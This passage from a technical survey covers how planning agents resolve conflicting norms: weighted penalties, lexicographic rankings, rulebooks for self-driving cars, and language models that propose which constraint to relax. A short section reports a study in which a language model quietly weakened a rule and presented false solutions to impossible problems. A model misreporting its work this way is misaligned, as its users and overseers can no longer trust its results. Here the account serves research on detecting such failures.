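Some critics object to adding penalties at all, whatever the weights. Suppose an agent is asked for a ten-page file. It can send all ten pages now without consent, or wait ten hours for consent. A clerk could also spend six hours removing sensitive material, after which the agent would send six pages without consent. If the penalty is a for each page sent without consent and b for each hour of delay, with both weights positive, the three plans have total penalties of 10a, 10b and 6a + 6b. When a is no greater than b, the clerk's plan has a penalty of at least 12a, so sending everything now scores lower. When b is no greater than a, it has a penalty of at least 12b, so waiting scores lower. Minimising the total therefore never selects the clerk's plan, although neither of the other plans is better on both consent and delay, and many people would prefer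 it.

The objection applies only when an agent can break norms to different degrees. If each norm is either kept or broken and has its own weight, then for any minimal correction set there are weights that make the solver choose it. Give each norm in the set a weight of 1, and give every other norm a weight larger than the set's total. Any plan that breaks a norm outside the set then has a higher total penalty, and no plan breaks only part of the set, because the set is minimal. For example, to make the records agent telephone, the hospital can give L and Q a weight of 1 and C and D a weight of 3.

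Even for norms that an agent can break by degrees, the designer can give the compromise the lowest total penalty by making penalties grow faster than the breach. Suppose each page sent without consent and each hour of delay adds 1 point, with 5 more points for sending more than six pages without consent and 5 more for a delay of more than six hours. The two extreme plans then total 15 points each, and the compromise totals 12. MaxSMT can express such thresholds directly. Tummala and Inclezan's speeding tiers also use thresholds, but their penalties level off at the top, which favours extremes. A designer who thinks two breaches together are worse than the sum of their weights can also add a soft constraint against the combination.

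Another approach is to keep the penalty for each norm separate instead of adding them into one total. A plan is Pareto-optimal if no other plan does better on one norm without doing worse on another, and all three plans for the ten-page file meet this test. Multi-objective versions of MaxSAT can be used to find such plans, and *Certifying Pareto-Optimality in Multi-Objective Maximum Satisfiability* (2025) covers proofs that a solver's answers are Pareto-optimal. The resulting list includes the clerk's compromise as well as the two extremes, but the agent still needs a person or another rule to choose among them.

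## Ranking the rules and breaking the lowest ones least

A hospital committee may agree that consent matters more than the recorded line without knowing how many times more. Ranking the norms lets the committee specify that order without choosing numerical weights. The planner compares plans on the highest-ranked norm first and uses lower norms only to break ties, so no number of lower-ranked breaches can outweigh a higher-ranked one.

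Gasparini, Norman and Kollingbaum (2017), in *Severity-sensitive norm-governed multi-agent planning*, argue that an agent making a decision knows only that breaking some norms is more serious than breaking others. Courts set penalties after the event, when they know the circumstances, but an agent has to choose beforehand. Criminal law sorts offences into classes such as misdemeanour and felony, and security services treat disclosing one secret document as worse than disclosing any number of restricted ones. On a single scale of penalties, enough minor breaches add up to a major one, which Gasparini and colleagues call an additive fallacy. In their main example, a drone and a helicopter guard a harbour. The drone should not reveal its location, but somebody must intercept any unauthorised boat, and failing to do so is the more severe breach. If the helicopter is short of fuel, the drone should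 intercept the boat, even if it reveals its location several times.

A ranking also makes decisions easier to explain. Grandi and colleagues point out that when a ranking puts one plan above another, a single norm or set of norms always accounts for the difference. The records office could tell a complainant that its agent woke the daughter because consent ranks above the rules on telephoning. If the agent had used weights, the office would have to explain that the weights of the telephoning rules, 4 and 2, add up to less than the 7 given to consent.

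### Comparing plans one norm at a time

The norms are numbered from 1, the highest, to n, the lowest, and vᵢ(p) is how much plan p breaks norm i, with 0 for full compliance. A lexicographic ordering compares plans the way a dictionary orders words, by the first place they differ. Plan p is better than plan q if vᵢ(p) < vᵢ(q) at the first i where these two values differ.

Suppose the hospital ranks D above C, C above L, and L above Q. Each plan either keeps or breaks each norm, so every degree is 0 or 1.

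| Plan | D | C | L | Q | Total with weights 8, 5, 4, 2 | Total with weights 8, 4, 2, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone first, then send | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 3 |
| Send now | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| Wait until the morning | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 8 |

Waiting breaks D, so it ranks below the other two plans. Those two tie on D, but telephoning the daughter does better on C, so the agent telephones her and the planner never has to check L or Q. The weights 8, 5, 4 and 2 rank the rules in the same order, but with them the agent sent the record without consent.

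Redrafting the norms matters less here than it does when a planner counts breaches. If the hospital merges L and Q into one sentence, or splits C into two clauses that share C's place in the ranking, the planner still chooses to telephone. The hospital does not need a complete ranking for this case. A committee need only agree that delivery (D) and consent (C) each matter more than either rule on telephoning (L and Q). Four of the 24 possible rankings meet this condition, and the planner telephones under all four. Under the other 20, it chooses "send now" in ten and "wait" in ten.

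Where the agent's task ranks is especially important. Grandi and colleagues rank an agent's goals among its values and call the goals' position the agent's degree of morality. Their blood-delivery robot normally ranks the ban on danger first, the ban on annoying people second and prompt delivery third, so it asks the person in its way to move. For an urgent delivery, a designer can move the goal up to second place. The robot then sounds its horn, except near the operating theatre, where doing so would break the ban on danger, which still ranks first. If the hospital moved D to the bottom of its own ranking, the records agent would wait until morning.

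### Below the first conflict

If a plan can only keep or break each norm, a solver can find the best plan by adding the norms one at a time, from highest ranked to lowest. In the records office, the solver adds D to the facts and finds a plan, then adds C and still finds one. When it adds L, it returns "unsatisfiable".

Some planners stop at the first norm they cannot guarantee. *Minimum-violation LTL Planning with Conflicting Specifications* (Tůmová, Reyes Castro and colleagues, 2013) describes earlier work in which the planner receives an ordered list of formulas, looks for the largest m such that it can guarantee the first m whatever disturbances arise, and ignores the rest. A lexicographic planner skips only the norm it cannot satisfy and goes on to try those below it.

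Both methods call the daughter in the original case, because no plan that keeps D and C can keep L or Q. If she were awake and could answer a written message on an unrecorded chat service, a message would break L but not Q. The lexicographic planner would send the message. A planner that stops at L would not rank the message above a call, so it might break the rule against night calls unnecessarily. Grandi and colleagues prove that this cannot happen under a lexicographic ordering, because the best plan always breaks a set of norms that is minimal by inclusion. Both methods satisfy the same norms above the first conflict, so the only advantage of stopping early is a shorter calculation.

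"Priority" does not always mean a ranking in this literature. Tůmová and colleagues describe a robot's missions as having priorities, but their planner gives each mission a reward and maximises the sum, so several low-reward missions can together outweigh a high-reward one.

### When weights reproduce a ranking

A designer with a weighted MaxSAT solver can still use it for a ranking, provided that the weights are far enough apart. Let wᵢ be the weight of norm i, and take two plans that first differ at norm i, where p keeps the norm and q breaks it. Their penalties for all higher norms are equal and cancel out. The hardest case for p is that it breaks every norm below i while q breaks none of them. Even then p has the lower total if

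wᵢ > wᵢ₊₁ + wᵢ₊₂ + … + wₙ.

When this holds for every norm, minimising the total penalty always gives the same result as the ranking. If it fails for some norm, and the agent must break either that norm alone or all the lower ones, minimising the total penalty gives a different result from the ranking, or a tie.

The weights 8, 5, 4 and 2 fail the test twice, because 5 is less than 4 + 2 and 8 is less than 5 + 4 + 2. The weights 8, 4, 2 and 1 pass, since 8 exceeds 7, 4 exceeds 3 and 2 exceeds 1. The last column of the table shows that with these weights telephoning comes first, sending second and waiting third, which agrees with the ranking.

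Doubling at each step gives the smallest whole-number weights that always work. With 200 norms, the highest weight would be 2¹⁹⁹, a 60-digit number. In practice, some combinations of breaches may be impossible, and then smaller weights are enough. The records office's three plans require only that L + Q < C < D, which the weights 8, 7, 4 and 2 satisfy.

If a plan can break norm j by up to mⱼ steps, with a penalty of wⱼ for each step, the condition becomes

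wᵢ > mᵢ₊₁wᵢ₊₁ + … + mₙwₙ.

No finite weights reproduce the ranking if breaches can differ by arbitrarily small amounts. Suppose the hospital assigns a million penalty points per hour of delay and one point for a breach of consent. A delay of a thousandth of a second then adds about 0.28 points, so the weights favour the delay over the breach of consent. Under a ranking with D at the top, avoiding the delay would take priority. A larger weight on delay narrows the range of delays for which the two methods disagree but doesn't eliminate it.

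### Rulebooks and incomparable plans

Official rules often come without a complete ranking. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from Singapore's two official driving handbooks. One advises drivers to leave a one-metre gap when passing a parked vehicle, and the other prohibits crossing a solid double white line. If a vehicle is badly parked beside such a line, a car may be unable to pass without breaking one of these rules.

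*Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) presents a format for partially ranked rules, which nuTonomy used in its self-driving cars. A rule is a function that gives each possible outcome a number, 0 for compliance and higher numbers for worse violations. A rulebook is a set of rules in which any two may be ranked one above the other, ranked equally or left unranked. Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if, for every rule that x breaks more badly than y does, there is a higher-ranked rule that x breaks less badly than y does.

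Censi and colleagues apply this to a car with an obstacle in its lane and four possible paths. Path a ends behind the obstacle. Path b stays in the lane but passes too close to the obstacle. Paths c and d leave a proper gap but cross the lane boundary, and d is longer than c. The rulebook puts "do not get blocked" at the top and "take a short path" at the bottom, with "stay in the lane" and "keep clear of obstacles" unranked between them. Path a therefore ranks below all the others, and c ranks above d, but b and c are incomparable. If the designer ranks lane keeping above clearance, b is best, and under the opposite ranking, c is best. When they tried both rankings in their planner, the car stayed in its lane under one and crossed the boundary under the other.

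The records office can face the same difficulty. If the hospital puts D at the top and Q at the bottom but leaves C and L unranked, waiting is the worst plan, but sending now and telephoning are incomparable. A ranking of norms also cannot resolve a conflict between two instances of the same duty, such as when two patients' records are due at once and the agent can send only one in time.

Censi and colleagues see incomparable outcomes as an advantage because they let manufacturers decide details that the regulator does not care about. Their planner still needs a complete order before it can choose a path, so developers resolve the remaining ambiguities. This is reasonable for choosing which side of a gap to favour, but in the hospital it would let a developer decide whether a patient's record may leave without consent. Censi and colleagues accept that engineers should not settle such matters,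 and want regulation to set the rules and priorities that concern safety and liability after public debate.

They also prove that developers can extend a rulebook in three ways without reversing any preference it already contains. Developers can rank a pair of unranked rules, add a new rule below all the existing ones, or merge rules of equal rank into a single score, such as a weighted sum. Adding a rule anywhere else can reverse existing preferences. A hospital could therefore approve a short rulebook and let each department extend it, although a department that merged two rules would have to choose weights for them.

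NuTonomy's cars used about 15 rules. Censi and colleagues estimate that covering all the traffic rules of Massachusetts or Singapore, including details such as not scaring farm animals, would take about 200 rules in a dozen priority groups. Rulebooks include no concept of infeasibility, so the car has to pick the least catastrophic outcome even if every outcome is catastrophic.

### How badly a plan breaks a rule

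When a plan can break a norm to different degrees, the designer has to choose how to measure the violation. Censi and colleagues offer three measures for a speed limit of 45 km/h. The simplest assigns 1 to any trip that exceeds the limit and 0 to all others. The second is the time spent above the limit, and the third multiplies that time by the largest excess over the limit. The table applies all three to two trips.

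| Measure | Ten seconds at 50 km/h | Two seconds at 90 km/h | Better trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any speeding at all | 1 | 1 | Neither |
| Seconds above the limit | 10 | 2 | Two seconds at 90 |
| Seconds × largest excess | 50 | 90 | Ten seconds at 50 |

With the simplest measure, a car that has to exceed the speed limit briefly has no reason to slow down again. Censi and colleagues therefore advise designers to think mainly about what an agent should do when it has to break the rule. For collisions with people, they suggest measuring the kinetic energy that reaches human bodies, so that a car brakes as hard as it can when it cannot avoid a collision. Grandi and colleagues concede that their system is less suited to values that an agent satisfies by degree.

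### Searching for the least violating path

Minimum-violation planning computes the plan that breaks the norms least, given a measure of violation and a priority among norms. *Incremental Sampling-based Algorithm for Minimum-violation Motion Planning* (Reyes Castro, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2013) applied it to cars that may be unable to reach their destination without temporarily breaking a traffic rule. The paper extended a method from *Least-violating control strategy synthesis with safety rules* (Tůmová, Hall and colleagues, 2013) that required a fixed, finite model of the vehicle's possible movements.

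They write each traffic rule in temporal logic and divide the car's path into stretches, each with a duration. To measure how badly a path breaks a rule, they ask which stretches one would have to delete for the rest of the path to comply. If I is such a set of stretches, dᵢ is the duration of stretch i and w is the rule's weight, the violation is

min over I of Σ w·dᵢ, summed over the stretches i in I.

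They sort the rules into ranked classes, add up each path's violations within each class, and compare the paths lexicographically by these totals. If two paths tie on every class, the car takes the faster one.

To find such a path, the program turns each rule into an automaton, a machine that reads a path stretch by stretch and accepts it if it complies. It then adds transitions that let the path break the rule for a penalty. Next it picks random positions on the road, connects nearby ones with curves that the car can drive, and stores the least violating route to each combination of position and automaton state. Whenever going through a new position gives a better route to a neighbour, the program switches to that route. As the number of positions grows, the stored path approaches the best possible one.

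In the experiments, the highest class contains the rule against driving on the sidewalk, and the next contains the rule against crossing a solid centre line. The lowest class contains the rules against driving in the wrong direction, with weight 1, and crossing a dotted line, with weight 10. Each line crossing incurs a fixed penalty, regardless of how long it takes. In one scenario, the car has to pass two obstacles in its lane. With only the sidewalk and direction rules, it returns to its own lane between them. When the dotted-line rule is added, returning would give a violation of 87.4, compared with 84.1 for staying in the wrong lane, so the car stays there. The direction and dotted-line rules are in the same class, so the outcome depends on their weights and not on the ranking.

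A planner that stops searching early can break a high-ranked rule more often than necessary. In one run, the first path crossed a solid line twice, with violations of (0, 2, 48.1) for the three classes, and a later path crossed it once, with (0, 1, 25.17). Reyes Castro and colleagues also ran the planner on a golf cart at about 10 km/h on a Singapore campus, where the cart moved into the oncoming lane to pass a stalled vehicle and then returned.

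The method considers only paths that reach the destination, which in effect ranks arrival above every traffic rule. If the sidewalk were the only way through, the car would drive on it. But the program rejects any path through an obstacle, so avoiding obstacles is a hard constraint.

### Packing a ranking into one number

*Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (Halder, Kiltz and colleagues, 2026) presents a much faster planner for completely ranked rules. It is meant to run when a car's other planners cannot find a path that satisfies every rule, with a safety operator or an automated checker approving its manoeuvres. Signal temporal logic expresses rules about quantities that change over time, such as distance and speed. Its robustness measure is positive if a path satisfies a rule with room to spare and negative if the path breaks it.

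Standard robustness measures either the depth of a violation or its duration. Suppose two cars swing equally far out of their lane to overtake, and only one returns. A measure of depth gives both the same score, because it records only the worst moment. Halder and colleagues combine depth and duration. For each moment within a violation, they multiply the time since the violation began by w/K and add the depth at that moment, where K is the number of time steps in the plan and w is an adjustable weight. The largest sum is the size of the violation. Raising w gives more priority to keeping violations short relative to keeping them shallow.

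In the main experiments, w and K are both 15 and each step lasts 0.2 seconds, so an extra 0.2 seconds outside the lane counts as much as an extra metre of distance from it. This trade-off is part of the measure for a single rule, so the ranking of the rules does not affect it.

The choice of measure can change how the car drives. At a simulated intersection with an ambulance approaching from behind, the car moved aside and then returned to its lane under most of the measures the researchers tried. Under one that counted only duration, it drove off the road and did not return. Average planning times were similar for all the measures, between 355 and 384 milliseconds.

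The planner next rounds each violation to one of a small number of levels, partly because strict ranking is too sensitive to tiny differences. If one path violates two rules by 3.005 and 100, and another violates them by 3.006 and 2, strict ranking chooses the first path because of a difference of 0.001, even though it breaks the lower-ranked rule fifty times as badly. Rounding also lets the planner combine the ranked violations into one number.

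Their running example is a car approaching a broken-down vehicle. Its rules, from highest to lowest rank, are to avoid collisions, make progress and stay in the lane. The planner divides violations of these rules into 1, 6 and 3 steps above zero, which take 1, 3 and 2 binary digits to write. It joins the three values into a single binary number, with the highest-ranked rule on the left. This equals multiplying the collision value by 32 and the progress value by 4, then adding the results to the lane value.

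| Path | Collision | Lack of progress | Out of lane | Combined cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overtakes and returns to the lane | 0 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Overtakes and stays outside the lane | 0 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Gets furthest and stays outside the lane | 0 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| Never leaves the lane | 0 | 5 | 0 | 20 |
| Hits the vehicle | 1 | 4 | 0 | 48 |

The multipliers satisfy the condition for weights with several steps. The worst lane violation adds 3, which is less than 4, and the worst combination of lane and progress violations adds 6 × 4 + 3 = 27, which is less than 32. With rounding, an ordinary optimiser that minimises the combined cost therefore follows the ranking exactly. Twelve rules in the larger experiments, two with a single step and ten with 31 steps, need only 52 binary digits.

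Halder and colleagues compared this with the usual method, which minimises the violation of the highest rule, fixes that value as a constraint, and moves on to the next rule. On 1,750 simulated traffic scenarios, the usual method found no acceptable path in 51.3% of cases. Acceptable paths may well have existed in those cases, since both methods relied on random samples and the usual one had to discard every sample that missed a value it had already fixed. In the remaining scenarios, the two methods found solutions of almost equal quality, but the usual method took 4.9 seconds on average, compared with 0.38 seconds for the method using the combined number. The new solver also did at least as well as each of five other solvers in 74% to 93% of the scenarios.

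The solver relies on samples, so it cannot guarantee the best path. On 10,000 small problems with known solutions, its combined penalty was on average 0.26% above the optimum, compared with 4.13% for an earlier version. These percentages barely reflect how well the solver follows low-ranked rules, because if a path has to break a high-ranked rule, even the worst possible breach of the lowest rule adds only a tiny fraction to the combined penalty.

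### A trivial breach of a high norm

Under a strict ranking, breaches of minor norms can never add up to outweigh a breach of consent, but even a trivial breach of a high norm outweighs a grave breach of a lower one. Suppose the hospital measures D by the probability that the record arrives late. That probability is 0.1% if the agent sends the record now and 0.3% if it telephones first. The plans no longer tie on D, so the agent sends the record without consent, although the hospital's ranking has not changed. The agent will choose any plan that makes the record slightly more likely to arrive in time, whatever it does to the patient's privacy. Because small risks are common, plans rarely tie exactly on the highest norm, and the norms below it may hardly ever affect the choice.

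A collision experiment by Censi and colleagues shows how far a ranking can sacrifice a lower norm to satisfy a higher one. A simulated car is travelling at 9.5 metres per second when two vehicles appear about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, too close for the car to stop. If all collisions count equally, the car swerves into the opposite lane, where it has more room to brake and so hits the other vehicle more slowly. If collisions that are the car's own fault rank above those that others cause, the car stays in its lane and hits the vehicle driving on the wrong side, accepting a faster crash to avoid being at fault. Some people will defend that choice, but the ranking would give the same result even if the crash were much faster.

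Security classifications have the same weakness. Most people would rather have one canteen menu marked "secret" leak than ten thousand personnel files marked "restricted", even though "secret" is the higher classification. A defender of rankings can answer that the hospital or security service needs better norms, such as a high-ranked ban on mass disclosure. That works, but someone has to decide how many files count as "mass" disclosure.

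Rounding is a more general reply. If the hospital treats every risk of lateness below 1% as zero, sending now and telephoning tie on D again, and the agent telephones. In the overtaking example, the best path without rounding is the one that gets furthest, even though the car never returns to its lane. Rounding makes three paths tie on progress, and the one where the car returns to its lane wins.

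A designer can get a similar result by splitting a norm. The hospital could put "the risk of lateness stays below 1%" at the top of the ranking and "the risk of lateness is as small as possible" at the bottom. The agent then reduces a risk already below 1% only when it can do so without breaking another norm.

Telling the planner to ignore any difference in risk smaller than one percentage point is less safe than grouping risks into fixed steps, because it can leave the planner with no best plan. Suppose plans A, B and C have risks of 0%, 0.6% and 1.2%, and disclose three, two and one of the patient's personal details. B beats A because their risks are close and B discloses less, and C beats B for the same reason. But A beats C because A's risk is more than a point lower, so every plan loses to another. Fixed steps avoid such cycles because each plan is scored on its own, but they can separate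 nearly equal risks. If a step ends at 1%, risks of 0.99% and 1.01% count as different, while 0.01% and 0.99% count as the same.

Halder and colleagues found that finer steps bring the rounded solution closer to the exact ranking. In one test with eight rules and steps 2.5 units wide, the rounded solution broke the second rule more than necessary and satisfied the third, which the exact solution broke. The average excess violation was 0.9 units per rule, and it fell as the steps became finer. Finer steps therefore help a designer who wants the exact ranking and rounds only to save time, but they also let trivial breaches decide the result again, which some designers use rounding to prevent.

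Setting the width of the steps therefore means choosing between norms. If the hospital lowers its limit from 1% to 0.2%, sending the record now still counts as no risk but telephoning does not, so the agent sends it without consent. Whoever sets the limit decides how much extra risk of delay to accept for the sake of the patient's consent, which is the kind of comparison the committee could not make when it chose a ranking.

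Limits are still easier to set than weights when the facts suggest where to set them. A surgeon can say how late a record may arrive before the operation suffers, without any opinion on privacy. Halder and colleagues have no such basis for most of the steps in their planner. They set the range for each rule by hand, because distances, speeds and other quantities vary so much in size, and then divide it into equal steps. They leave an automatic method for later work.

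## Judging each conflict in context

An agent with fixed weights or a fixed ranking chooses its plan using only the encoded facts, so it treats two situations with the same encoding the same way. If those situations require different plans, the agent will be wrong in at least one of them, whatever the weights or ranking.

In one version of the records office case, the daughter rang the ward at half past ten to ask for news, so a call at eleven would wake nobody. In another, the patient once told a nurse that the daughter must never hear about the illness. Most people would favour telephoning in the first version and reject it in the second. But each plan breaks the same norms in both versions, so an agent with the weights 8, 5, 4 and 2 sends the record without consent both times, and one that ranks D, C, L and Q in that order telephones both times.

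The designer can add the missing fact to the formulas, for instance by allowing night calls to relatives who have just rung. This works for facts the designer thinks of, but ten yes-or-no facts already give 1,024 possible situations, and the decisive fact may be one that nobody expected. Jones and colleagues conclude that an agent has to work out during the conflict which facts are relevant to it. They outline a process in which the agent recognises that the conflict is new, classifies it, looks for relevant information, compares possible courses of action, and checks that the chosen one has resolved the conflict. They support the argument with simulations of a naval drone ship.

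### A sailor overboard and four pirate attacks

In the first simulation, the ship has urgent orders to return to base. Twenty nautical miles from port, it discovers that a sailor fell overboard somewhere between 5 and 15 miles back. It has enough fuel to backtrack about 10 miles, so it can safely search only about half that stretch. Jones and colleagues ran 1,000 simulated cases with policies that weigh rescue against return, varying the relative weight and the fuel margin at which the ship turns back.

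A well-tuned weighted policy stops searching at about the point where more searching would save few extra sailors and prevent many safe returns. It does well on both totals, but in some runs the ship turns back after it has spotted the sailor. Another policy does nearly as well on both totals. It gives up a fruitless search slightly earlier, but once the ship has spotted the sailor, it always completes the rescue before heading home. The weighted policy gives rescue the same weight whether the sailor may be somewhere in the search area or is visible to the crew, while people tend to regard rescue as a duty once they have seen the person.

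This case is weaker evidence against rules written in advance than it first appears, because the better policy is itself a fixed rule. A designer who has noticed the distinction can write "never abandon a sailor whom the ship has spotted" and rank it first. The simulation shows that the original norms were too coarse, but it supports judging conflicts in context only if designers will often miss such distinctions.

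In the second simulation, pirates attack four merchant ships at once, and the drone ship can reach only one in time. All four demands come from the same duty, so ranking duties cannot settle which ship to protect. Jones and colleagues compared three strategies over 1,000 cases: protect the closest ship, the one that would fetch the highest ransom, or the one with the largest expected saving, which is the ransom multiplied by the chance of arriving in time. If the drone ship has a 20% chance of saving a ship with a ransom of 10 million, the expected saving is 2 million. It would do better to protect a ship with a ransom of 4 million that it has an 80% chance of saving, because the expected saving is 3.2 million.

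This strategy avoided the most ransom on average, which is unsurprising because it maximises that amount. A navy that counted crew members instead might send the drone ship elsewhere. The locations and the odds do not determine whether a navy should count ransom or crew members.

A variation with water cannons gives a better example of a fact nobody could have listed. A memo from command reports that shipowners are now installing water cannons, which can hold off pirates, on merchant ships of all sizes. If two of the four merchant ships have them and the agent ignores the memo, it sometimes protects a ship that could have defended itself and leaves another exposed. An agent that considers the memo avoids this. Jones and colleagues add that the same news in a random social media post should count for less, so the agent also has to assess its sources.

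Sometimes the missing fact removes the conflict. The drone ship, which is supposed to inspect drifting objects, encounters one during a pirate attack. Its small aircraft, carried for tracking lifeboats, could mark the object with a beacon so that the ship can deal with the pirates first and inspect the object later. Jones and colleagues give no simulation results for this case, but it points to a weakness that better weights cannot fix. In the records office, the daughter might be at the patient's bedside in the other hospital, where a nurse could hand her a consent form. The designer encoded "consent tonight requires a call" as a hard fact, but in this case it is false. The solver would never find the plan that satisfies all four norms, because adjusting the weights or rankings changes only how it treats the norms, not the facts it was given.

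These simulations leave two large gaps. Jones and colleagues did not test human judgements, so the claim that people would object to a policy rests on earlier research and on their own view of what people would expect. They also assume that the agent already has the relevant knowledge, rather than building one that finds it. They compared ten earlier methods against seven kinds of knowledge that such an agent needs, and none fully covered all seven. The rulebooks of Censi and colleagues met one requirement in part and missed the other six. That assessment is somewhat harsh. It describes rulebooks as suited only to rules that contradict each other, but Censi and colleagues also used them to choose between two unavoidable collisions, where the situation caused the conflict.

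### A language model proposes the change

Language models are an obvious candidate for this kind of judgement, because their training covers far more of ordinary life than any list of formulas. The travel planner of Hao and colleagues uses one to repair infeasible requests, in a loop with five steps:

1. The solver Z3 proves that no itinerary satisfies the request and returns a core. In one example, the core contains the requirement for a valid flight on the first leg.
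2. The language model reads the core and gathers information with search tools. Here it looks up flights from St. Petersburg to Rockford and finds none.
3. It searches for destinations with available flights and suggests one of them to the traveller.
4. The traveller accepts, refuses or states a preference. After a refusal, the language model suggests something else.
5. The language model writes the accepted change into the code, and Z3 runs again. If the result is still "unsatisfiable", the new core starts another round.

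Within 20 rounds, the loop made 81.6% of 39 infeasible international requests and 91.7% of 12 infeasible US domestic requests solvable. These are early results with GPT-4 and simulated travellers. One traveller accepted every suggestion, and each of the others refused to change one thing, such as the budget or the airline. On the international requests, success ranged from 61.5% for the traveller with a fixed budget to 92.3% for the one who accepted everything.

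Hao and colleagues also removed parts of the system to see how much each contributed, with a limit of ten rounds.

| Version | International requests made solvable | US requests made solvable |
|---|---|---|
| Full loop | 78.6% | 85.0% |
| Language model does not see the core | 63.7% | 80.0% |
| Traveller answers only "agree" or "disagree" | 70.8% | 70.9% |
| No solver | 25.2% | 25.0% |

Removing the solver hurt results the most, although the version without it was also limited to one attempt. A language model may suggest a sensible change that still leaves the request infeasible, and it cannot reliably check this without a solver.

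A later system addresses whether a conflict lies in the request or in the language model's translation of it, a question that comes before any relaxation. *From Errors to Proofs* (Sarkar, 2026) tests this on 77 problems such as rosters, seating plans and map colouring, 14 of which had no solution. A language model wrote the formulas and could revise them up to three times if the solver found no answer. When DeepSeek-V3.2 was told only that no answer existed, it ended up presenting false solutions to 11 of the 14 impossible problems. When it was given a minimal core, it did so for only one.

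One of the impossible problems was to colour four points, each connected to all the others, with three colours so that connected points differed. DeepSeek-V3.2 weakened the rule about connected points, and the solver then returned a colouring in which two of them had the same colour. The solver worked correctly, since the colouring satisfied the formulas it had received. A guard that lets a language model rewrite its norms can fail in the same way, by producing a valid proof that the plan complies with rules the hospital never adopted.

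Sarkar credits the improvement to the core, but the message with the core also included an instruction, absent from the plain message, to leave the formulas unchanged if the problem was truly infeasible. That instruction may have mattered more in the colouring example, where the core contained a single rule and so did little to locate the conflict. The other model tested, Gemma 4 with 31 billion parameters, invented no solutions under either message.

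Newer travel benchmarks suggest that language models still struggle to recognise conflicts and to infer what people want. *Trip+* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on conversations with 570 user turns. At each turn, the model had to produce a plan, ask for clarification or report that no solution existed, and the models made mistakes in choosing among these. *TREK* (Qi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) included 267 provably infeasible tasks among its 800 and gave full marks for a refusal that named the right cause. The best of the 15 models, GPT-5.6, produced a plan that met every requirement in 46.2% of the 533 solvable tasks.

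Its main difficulty was with needs that travellers had not stated, such as the facilities an elderly or disabled traveller requires. GPT-5.6 met these needs in 46.3% of the tasks where they applied, but scored at least 86.7% on every other kind of requirement. Judging a conflict in context depends heavily on the ability to recognise unstated needs. But the benchmark may understate this ability, because Qi and colleagues score these needs against a fixed list of facilities for each type of traveller, so a sensible choice outside the list earns no credit.

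### Limits on what the language model may change

Designers can give the language model more or less control over the relaxation. In *Learn to Relax with Large Language Models* (2025), the model reads a description of the problem and gives each constraint a weight from 0 to 1. It also sets a range for how far each constraint may move, where a factor of 1 keeps the original limit and a higher factor allows a controlled violation. A committee no longer has to choose the numbers, but the language model then makes all the comparisons that the committee found difficult.

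The language model has a much smaller role in the drone planner from *LLM-Enabled Low-Altitude UAV Natural Language Navigation via Signal Temporal Logic Specification Translation* (Ping, Ding and colleagues, 2026). The planner translates a spoken-style instruction into a formula about positions and times, and an optimiser looks for a flight path that satisfies it. If none exists, the optimiser finds a minimal core, which the program traces back to parts of the formula. For each conflicting requirement, the language model chooses whether to relax the timing or the condition itself. It cannot choose both, and it does not set how much to relax.

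The optimiser then works out how much to relax each limit, with a penalty on the total relaxation. The program writes the new limits into the formula and computes a path that satisfies it exactly. Suppose an operator asks for a photograph of a roof from within five metres, taken in the next minute. If the drone cannot get there in time, it could take the picture late or from further away. Ping and colleagues argue that the smallest change in the formula may be the wrong one, because it can weaken the purpose of the task when the deadline was negotiable. The original wording may show whether the operator cares more about the deadline or the distance, and the language model can use it, whereas the optimiser works only with numbers.

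Ping and colleagues give the language model no choice about the rules on obstacles and no-fly zones, so even a persuasive instruction cannot make it relax them. This is a sensible protection against bad judgement, but it also prevents justified exceptions. The planner could not, for example, let a drone carrying a defibrillator cross the corner of a no-fly zone to save a life. Someone has still decided in advance which norms are fixed, and the language model judges only the rest.

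*An LLM-Based Assistance System for Intuitive and Flexible Capability-Based Planning* (Vieira da Silva, König and Gehlhoff, 2026) describes a system that uses language models to repair plans for a modular production line. A database lists what each machine can do, and an SMT solver combines these capabilities into a plan. If the solver finds no plan, one language model analyses the unsatisfiable core and proposes a change to the database. A second language model applies the change once a user approves it. All five cases that needed such repairs ended with a feasible plan in each of five runs.

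One request had two separate conflicts. It asked for a drilling depth of 2 mm when the drill's range was 5 to 10 mm, and for delivery to a station that did not match the one in the database. The solver found the second core only when it ran again after the user had approved the first repair, as happens in the records office when the solver reports one core at a time.

The same request also produced a repair that was formally correct but of no practical use. In two of five runs on the diagnosis of this case, the language model proposed making the destination the same as the starting station. This removed the conflict between the norms, but the planner then dropped the transport step, although the user had wanted the product moved. The proposals differed between runs even though Vieira da Silva and colleagues had used the language models' least random setting. They counted a repair as successful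 if the system applied the change and planning then succeeded, so their criteria would not detect this kind of failure.

### Why a feasible plan may relax the wrong norm

A solver can confirm that the remaining norms are satisfiable after a relaxation, but not that the agent gave up the right norm, because every correction set passes the same test. In the records office, the solver returns "satisfiable" whether the agent drops consent, timely delivery or the two rules on telephoning. An agent that always dropped consent would restore feasibility in 100% of such cases. To measure whether it relaxed the right norm, a researcher needs a separate standard for what the people concerned would give up.

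In *AWARE-US*, Kurmaz (2026) built a test with such a standard. It contains 122 searches of a car database, each with a fixed make, body style, transmission and drive, plus two or four further requirements such as a maximum price or minimum year. No car meets all the requirements of any search. Each search also has a hidden set of weights, and GPT-5 wrote a short first-person description of a buyer whose motives reflect them. The agent talks to the simulated buyer, collects the requirements, and must drop the one that matters least. Kurmaz checks whether the agent dropped the right requirement and whether it recommended the best car under the hidden weights.

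Kurmaz compared three ways for a language model to work out the buyer's priorities. In local weighting, the model asks about one attribute at a time and scores that attribute's importance from the answer. In global weighting, it assigns all the scores after reading the whole conversation. In pairwise ranking, it compares the requirements two at a time. Kurmaz also included two methods that ignore the buyer's priorities. A greedy search drops whichever requirement leaves the smallest non-empty list of cars, and a solver-style method, modelled on the system of Hao and colleagues, uses the core to find a repair.

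The table shows the results for the language model Qwen3-8B on searches with four requirements, where dropping any one of them would produce a match.

| Method | Ended with a feasible search | Dropped the right requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Solver-style repair | 100% | 10.0% |
| Greedy search | 100% | 12.5% |
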